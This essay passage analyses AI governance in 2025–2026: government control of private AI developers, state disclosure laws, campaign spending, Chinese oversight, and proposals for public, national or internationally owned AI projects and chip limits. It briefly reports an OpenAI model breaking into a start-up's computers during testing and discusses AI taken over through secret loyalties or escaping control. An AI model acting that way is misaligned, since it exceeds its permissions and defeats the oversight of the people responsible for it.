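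In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that slowing the research would be a mistake because discoveries would not stay inside one country or a few companies. The NSA had made the same kind of request to academics around 1980, also with limited results.

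### Fast control without clear rules

The four episodes show how much the government could get from private developers without a new law:

| Government action in 2026 | Form | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Designation of Anthropic, March | Binding on military contractors | Kept its restrictions and sued |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Licence requirement | Shut both models off within hours |
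| Limit on GPT-5.6, June | Request | Delayed the public launch by 13 days |
| Pause in cryptography research, December | Reported request | Restricted access to findings but announced no pause |

The government was most successful at delaying releases and least successful at changing what a company was willing to build or study. It also acted much faster than a statutory regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission took months to review a reactor, whereas the Commerce Department stopped two AI models on a Friday evening.

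Speed is valuable if a model really is dangerous, but here it made the process less fair and less predictable. Anthropic received no written evidence with the letter. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Since the department had published no standard, other developers could not tell in advance what would make a model safe enough. A government that can act this freely can also favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. The San Francisco ruling is evidence that this risk was real, although it concerned the Defense Department's label and not the export order.

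Unpredictable government decisions also weaken the incentive to be careful. If a company expects officials to judge it by its politics or its manners on the phone, it gains less from spending money on safeguards. With a published rule, the company could work out what it had to do, and a court could check the government's decision against the rule.

### California, New York and the attempts to override them

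States published some rules, but these mostly required companies to disclose information. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using computing power above a very high threshold. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

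AI companies do not need California's approval to train or release a model. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to model it on California's law and remove that prohibition. The final version requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, and creates a state office to oversee developers from 2027.

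Even disclosure laws met opposition in Washington. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to make the ban a condition of certain federal broadband funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Both Republicans and Democrats objected to giving up state laws without a federal replacement.

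In December 2025 Trump tried again with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts and on how much states want the money. Pillsbury reports that by June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. A bipartisan draft bill published around that time would have set up a federal system and temporarily overridden some state laws.

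Other members of Congress wanted more power over AI, especially after an OpenAI model broke into a start-up's computers during testing in July. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that week, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

### Amodei's proposed law

Dario Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published in November 2026, proposed federal legislation that would require frontier developers to assess the risks of their models, submit the models to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a training run that was too risky. A developer would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

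This went further than the state laws and the June order because it would cover training and a company's internal use of its models. A developer could use an unreleased dangerous model to build a more dangerous one, and neither export controls nor product licensing is designed to address that.

*Axios* reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic did stand to gain from it. A waiting period that binds every developer tends to keep companies in their current positions, which benefits whichever is ahead. Anthropic also had a less obvious interest in a statute, since clear criteria and a right of appeal would have helped it in June.

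But the capture argument is weaker here than against Altman's licensing proposal in 2023. The waiting period would slow the AI-assisted research that Anthropic's own plans depend on. Sacks had also defended the June order, which gave officials similar power over one company without any published rules. We could probably judge the risk of capture better from who appoints the evaluators, and whether they can later take jobs with the developers, than from who proposed the law.

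### Campaign money and the elections of November 2026

Companies also tried to influence who was elected. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light federal rules in place of state ones, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The group campaigned against candidates such as Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. By early 2026, Meta had put about $65 million into its own groups to support AI-friendly candidates in state elections.

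On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future alone had raised about six times as much. In 2025 Meta spent roughly $26 million on lobbying the federal government, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

The industry's campaign spending did not bring it a clear victory. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring safety rules had done well. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though a bill would still need Trump's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expected AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

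These results are weak evidence about what campaign money can do. According to Transformer, AI as an issue decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so a group's candidates may have lost because of a swing against their party. The money may also have made legislators reluctant to propose strict bills before the elections. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. This suggests that the president remained a bigger obstacle to regulation than the industry's campaign groups.

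### Private developers under the Chinese party-state

China's leading AI developers are mostly privately owned too. Alibaba's shares trade on stock exchanges, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund owned by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. But few people would say that private ownership prevents the state from controlling them.

Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and a model should refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it is not supposed to answer. Much of this testing concerns political content. In practice, the system works like a licence to sell, and American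 developers face no comparable requirement in the United States.

China's registration rules exempt research and models that a company does not offer to the public. An earlier draft also covered development, but regulators narrowed it after companies and academics objected. A developer can therefore train a model and use it internally without registration approval, and American export controls leave the same gap.

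The party-state has stronger tools than registration that do not require it to own shares. In November 2020 regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group from selling about $35 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators shortly before. Chinese law requires companies to support intelligence work and allow Communist Party organisations to operate inside them. In March 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports, which limited their travel abroad.

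The Chinese state owns shares in some private technology companies. In 2021 an entity backed by the internet regulator and other public bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. State investors later took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. These "golden shares" give officials a formal say over companies in which the state has invested very little. Several city governments have also made ordinary investments in the AI developer Zhipu, including more than one billion yuan (about $140 million) from Hangzhou investors in 2025.

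There is much less evidence about how officials use these holdings. The ByteDance and Alibaba stakes were in businesses that carry news and video, so the state may have wanted them mainly for censorship. Company records from early 2025 showed Liang in control of DeepSeek and listed no state shareholder. It is not publicly known whether a state-appointed director has ever delayed the training of a model, or how often officials give private instructions to companies in which the state has no stake.

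China's leaders could probably order the country's private AI developers to stop more easily than an American president could order American ones, because Chinese courts and media would offer little resistance. But the leaders also want those developers to succeed. In 2017 the government adopted a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the same leadership would have to order any pause.

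## Proposals for public, shared or international ownership of AI, 2024–2026

In June 2026 the American government showed how much control it had over AI companies it did not own. That month Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, announced a plan for the public to take half the stock of the largest of these companies. Three days later, President Trump told reporters that a public stake in the industry "would be a beautiful thing". Researchers had been working on larger changes, including a single national project, a laboratory shared by many governments and a company whose shares anyone in the world could buy.

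### Half the stock or 5%

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in the Senate on 18 June. Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a one-time tax in shares. According to the bill's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would also apply to suppliers of AI data centres and makers of advanced robots. A company such as Google, which has other large businesses, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

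A company with 100 million shares would hand over a 50% stake by issuing another 100 million, which would reduce an existing investor's 10% stake to 5%. The American Action Forum opposes the bill and points out that it would override the company rules that normally require directors or shareholders to approve new shares.

A fund in the Treasury would hold the stock and could never sell it. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund's value each year could give every American more than $1,000. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. One seat would go to an expert on AI safety.

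Trump had smaller, voluntary stakes in mind. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1–5%. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) reported that his administration had already taken 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, for $8.9 billion, and that the Cato Institute estimated it held stakes in roughly 20 private companies.

At the start of July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government 5% of its shares. That stake was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Sam Altman wanted other leading developers to give the same percentage to a common fund.

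Developers trained their AI models on the writing and pictures of millions of people, so Sanders thinks those people should profit too, through a public share, particularly if AI replaces their jobs. He also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and told the Associated Press (2026) that a gift of 5% and his own plan were "two very different things". Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government shareholdings overlook their civic benefits.

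The proposals differ in the voting power they would give the public. Non-voting stock would provide money but no say in decisions. A 5% holding, even with voting rights, could rarely decide a vote. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. Directors, not shareholders, decide whether to train a model, so the commission would get most of its power from choosing directors. Half the votes would usually be enough to choose them, because the other shareholders would seldom all vote together.

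Existing share structures might limit the public's voting power. Companies would pay the tax in exact proportion to their existing equity, so Meta's payment would presumably include half of Mark Zuckerberg's class of high-voting shares as well as half of the ordinary ones. Anthropic's founders, however, control a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic disclosed this share four months after Sanders introduced his bill. Unless the law specifically addressed it, the public could own half of Anthropic and still lose most votes.

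### The government as shareholder and regulator

A government that owned part of an AI developer would have a conflict of interest as both its owner and its regulator. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* raised this objection to OpenAI's offer. The offer became public days after the White House asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favour.

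A larger public stake would give a government more to lose from halting a dangerous model. If a halt cut the value of every AI company by a tenth, a government with 5% of OpenAI would lose about $4 billion on paper, or less than $13 per American. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and its yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person, which voters would notice. The smaller stake might hardly change the government's incentives, since the federal government already takes 21% of company profits in tax.

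The fund would also need its companies to earn far more than some of them do. In Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders said that the payments would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms were not profitable. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Anthropic expected before its share sale, a 5% dividend to all its shareholders would cost $75 billion a year, about ten times its annualized third-quarter adjusted operating profit. The commissioners would have a duty to keep the fund solvent as well as to promote public safety.

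OpenAI's executives suggested the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model, but that fund invests the state's oil income across financial markets, so its value does not depend on a few oil companies. If AI companies paid a tax in cash and the government invested it the same way, the public would share the gains and have less to lose from a pause in AI development. Congress could also have separate agencies hold the shares and set the safety rules, much as it split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

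Voting shares would let the commission choose directors who could delay a training run or limit a company's internal use of a model before there was any product to restrict. The export order of June 2026 did not offer this power. Whether the directors would use it depends on who appoints the commissioners. In 2026, that would have been a president who opposed strict regulation and wanted the companies to grow.

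Neither kind of shareholding would do much for an international agreement, because the US government can already bind its companies by law. Inspectors would still have to visit the same data centres and would see the same secrets. Americans who received a yearly payment from the industry might also be less willing to support a treaty that slowed it.

Nothing had come of these proposals by early December 2026. OpenAI's plan would probably need an act of Congress, and neither side had announced a deal. When Tom's Hardware covered the offer in July, Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the larger plan when they met. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Sanders can reintroduce it in a Senate that Democrats control,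 but Trump could still veto it.

### A single national project

Some writers want the state to take over AI companies completely. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls for expropriating the AI industry, which he considers deeply dangerous and increasingly part of the security state. According to a summary on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders proposed in the *Guardian* in August 2026 that the United States consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they proved financially unviable in the market.

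Their condition would make a public takeover much less expensive, because the American constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. At the expected valuation, Anthropic alone would have cost about $1.5 trillion, far more than a bankrupt developer would. After Anthropic's successful share sale in November, the chance to buy a bankrupt developer looked distant.

David Sacks objected that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. His objection is a problem for Ackerman, because nationalisation could bring AI and the security agencies closer together. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) places such proposals in a long line of demands for political control over new technologies.

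In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would change if the United States and its allies merged their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

Companies in the merged project would no longer race each other. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow a race and teams inside one project may still compete. Competition also has some good effects, since rival companies examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look responsible.

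The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might speed up the American project and lengthen its lead, which would allow a longer pause. As a hypothetical example, if pooling extended the lead from six months to twelve, the United States could pause for up to a year and still finish first. But if China responded by merging its own developers and gained six months, the American lead would return to six months and both countries would reach the dangerous stage sooner. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project, and a government that created the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause at all.

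Whether merging would improve security is uncertain for similar reasons. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best protection, but it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign agencies would attack it earlier and harder. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that merging would protect models better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal them and would have even more reason to try.

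Their main worry is concentrated power. When there are several developers, experts outside a company can expose its misconduct, and companies have to sell their best systems to keep up. A monopoly could keep its best systems to itself. A few insiders might train AI to be secretly loyal to them, and fewer independent experts would be able to discover it. The project would also work closely with the president, so the two would no longer act as checks on each other. Designers could add safeguards, such as letting private firms adapt and sell the project's models, but the project could survive without them, and its leaders could drop them once they had enough power.

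Hadshar and Davidson therefore lean against merging, though they say they could easily be wrong. They lean this way partly because they put the chance of AI escaping human control and taking over at less than 10%. Someone who thinks a takeover is much more likely will care most about being able to stop, which is simpler with a single project. One order would halt the work, with no American rival to take the lead, no competition lawsuit over a joint pause, and no similar employer for engineers who wanted to carry on. Hadshar and Davidson also assumed that governments could regulate the race between western companies fairly well. But by December 2026 Congress had passed no licensing law, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and its chief executive would not slow down alone. China might also lack the chips to respond as quickly as Hadshar and Davidson feared.

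This makes a good case for ending competition between American companies. It is much less convincing about competition between states, which drove Truman to pursue the hydrogen bomb even though the state had a monopoly. A law could also provide some of the benefit without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting several projects continue under a central body that must approve the training of any significantly more capable model.

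A merger would give a foreign government fewer sites to watch and one clear authority to negotiate with. If the project only trained models, inspectors could enter it without exposing unrelated customers' private data. But the United States would probably guard the project as closely as a weapons laboratory, and China would have good reason to see it as one. A national project might therefore make both countries less likely to want a limit, even if it made one somewhat easier to verify.

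### Sharing a project with other countries

Several proposals would spread ownership across borders to reduce this suspicion. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a company that foreigners could invest in and compares this plan with two others. A fourth proposal, Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, includes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies.

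| Model | Owners | Who would decide | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research body like CERN | Member states | A council of member states | The council, or the main funders by leaving |
| Shared company like Intelsat | Member states, according to what they invest and use | Members, mostly by weighted votes | A large enough majority, or the host government |
| Belfield's partnership | The United States, allies and companies | The partners, led by the United States | The United States, and allies if the terms allow |
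| Bostrom's company | Investors from any country | Directors and shareholders, some with extra votes | The directors or the host government |

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states, and each has one vote on its council. A similar body for AI would have no investors to satisfy, but it would need a great deal of public money and could be slow to set up. Secrecy would be a bigger problem. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and keep out of military work, which is easy because nobody can use a new particle as a weapon. An AI model could be used to attack a power grid, so an AI laboratory would have to protect its models from theft while employing people from many countries.

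Intelsat, founded in 1964 to build a global network of communications satellites, ran more like a business. Members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and their use of the system, and they earned a return. The United States held its share through Comsat, a private company created by Congress. American influence was greatest at first and declined as other countries gained power. Bostrom notes that a second chamber gave each country one vote and that some decisions required more than a simple majority.

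Intelsat shows that governments will put money into a venture led by another country if they get a useful service and some control. But it did not stop the Soviet Union and its allies from building their own system, Intersputnik, or several other countries from launching national or regional satellites. A shared AI project could not prevent rival projects either, unless its members agreed to close their own projects and forbid their companies to build frontier models.

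Belfield's partnership would carry out the largest training runs for the United States and its allies. He argues that it would be safer and more legitimate than a project run by a large technology company or a single state. It would also be easier to start than a global body, since the partners already share intelligence and military technology. Belfield does not expect rivals to join the American project, and China would be outside the partnership. He tries to deal with this through separate agreements on inspection and chips.

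A global CERN for AI would make verification easiest, because members' own scientists would work on the project and could see its work from the inside. It would also require the most agreement beforehand, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not reach such an agreement on atomic energy in 1946. An allied project would be easier to agree on but would include only the governments that least need reassurance. In either case, inspectors would still have to search for secret projects elsewhere.

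### A company open to the world's investors

Bostrom thinks governments could get many of the benefits of sharing AI without setting up anything so new. One or more ordinary companies would develop it, and people, pension funds and governments everywhere could buy their shares. Any one country's government might own up to a limit, such as 20%. China could then profit from an American company's success and have some influence over it, so China might feel less need to race or to sabotage the company. Bostrom accepts that this would not be enough to make rivals give up their own projects.

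Investors will only be reassured if they believe the host government will not take the company once it becomes immensely valuable. Bostrom proposes that the American government promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Treaties could strengthen the promise, and the company could put data centres in several countries. These protections are meant to prevent measures such as Sanders's 50% tax.

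Bostrom's plan would spread shares more evenly than influence. In his example, shares carry one, ten or 1,000 votes each, depending on their class. If 1% of the shares were in the top class and the rest in the bottom one, that 1% would carry about 91% of the votes. He would like both money and votes to be widely spread, but founders and favoured governments could still keep control, leaving other shareholders with little say. Public investors in Anthropic have been in that position since its share sale.

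### Is share ownership fairer than a national project?

Bostrom argues that foreign shareholding would be fairer to the world than an American project. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He puts the coefficient at 0.90–0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for an American project.

The second figure is correct on its assumptions. If the 4.2% of the world's people who live in the United States owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or 0.958. As Bostrom says, this makes the national project look more equal than it would be, because Americans would not have equal influence over it.

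The figure for share ownership is much less secure. Bostrom starts from the coefficient for global wealth, 0.889, and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. But wealth includes houses and land, which many people own who have no shares at all. If a fraction *f* of the world's people own shares, and the coefficient among those owners is *g*, then

coefficient for everyone = 1 − *f* × (1 − *g*)

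The table applies this to some invented cases:

| People who own shares | Coefficient if *g* = 0.7 | Coefficient if *g* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the world | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 20% of the world | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 40% of the world | 0.88 | 0.92 |

If *g* were 0.8, Bostrom's upper figure of 0.92 would thus require two fifths of humanity to own shares. If only a tenth did, share ownership would be more unequal than the American project. Pension funds and state investment funds raise the number of indirect owners, so his conclusion may still be right, but the gap between 0.92 and 0.96 is too small to establish it.

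A project owned equally by everyone in the United States and the European Union, about a tenth of the world's people, would also do well by the same method, though he does not test it. It would score about 0.90, so an allied partnership could match his company on this measure.

Bostrom also argues, independently of these numbers, that some of the profits would reach people who own no shares through taxes, and that several competing companies would pass more of the gains to customers than a monopoly would. These benefits depend on tax rates, prices and whether the host lets foreigners use the best models, which the coefficient does not measure.

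### Protecting investors and keeping the power to stop

Under Bostrom's plan, the host government would promise never to seize the company but would keep its power to regulate it. The government could forbid the company to release an unsafe model and stop it from developing better ones until they met safety standards.

A long halt can cost investors as much as a seizure, and they may demand compensation for either. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations by 2022. Vattenfall, a company owned by the Swedish state, took Germany to international arbitration, and other operators went to the German courts. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. It closed its last reactors in 2023, so investor protection made the closure more expensive but did not prevent it. Compensation for halting AI companies worth trillions of dollars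 could be far larger. A treaty could limit that compensation by stating that a halt for safety reasons does not count as expropriation.

Some of Bostrom's practical protections could interfere with a halt more directly. If a company kept data centres and copies of its models abroad, the American government might need another government's help to enforce an order there. Bostrom also suggests giving a group of countries electronic keys, so that enough of them acting together could shut down the company's American data centres. He intends this as a defence against seizure, but the countries could also use the keys to enforce a pause they had agreed on.

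Bostrom wants political and economic elites to invest so that they will oppose confiscation, and they would probably oppose an expensive pause too. However, people with savings across the economy would bear more of the harm from a catastrophe than a founder whose fortune is in one company. They might welcome some caution, although most of the harm would still fall on people who owned no shares.

Foreign shareholding would make developers somewhat more transparent. Unlike a state project, a listed company has to tell investors about its spending and main contracts, as Anthropic did in its filing. But rival governments would still want inspectors, because accounts do not show what a model can do and American rules can deny foreign investors access to sensitive information.

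### Limits on chips

A limit on computing hardware could apply to any of these owners. Belfield proposes an international agency that would check whether each country regulated frontier AI properly. Under a linked agreement, a country that failed the check could not import advanced chips. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention used similar trade penalties.

Chips are useful to inspectors because they limit how fast anyone can train a model. Suppose a treaty required permission for any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and each chip could do 10<sup>15</sup> useful calculations a second. A data centre with 50,000 of these chips could pass the limit in about 23 days, while one with 5,000 would need about 230. These times would be the same whether an army, a university or Google owned the chips, so inspectors who had counted the chips at each site would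 know which sites to watch. Large sites are also hard to hide, as Daley shows.

Inspectors can count chips without learning how they have been used. Checking their use could expose trade secrets if a company owns them, or military secrets if a defence ministry does. Ownership therefore affects verification mainly when a treaty allows a country to have the chips but restricts what it does with them. A treaty that limited the total number of chips would avoid much of this difficulty, as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have done for uranium mines. But such a limit would also restrict a large commercial industry that would be defended by the owners of today's AI companies, including any public fund that held shares in them.

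Chip limits become less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold. An import ban is also less of a threat to China if it can make enough advanced chips itself. China would then need other reasons to admit inspectors, such as the right to inspect American data centres in return.
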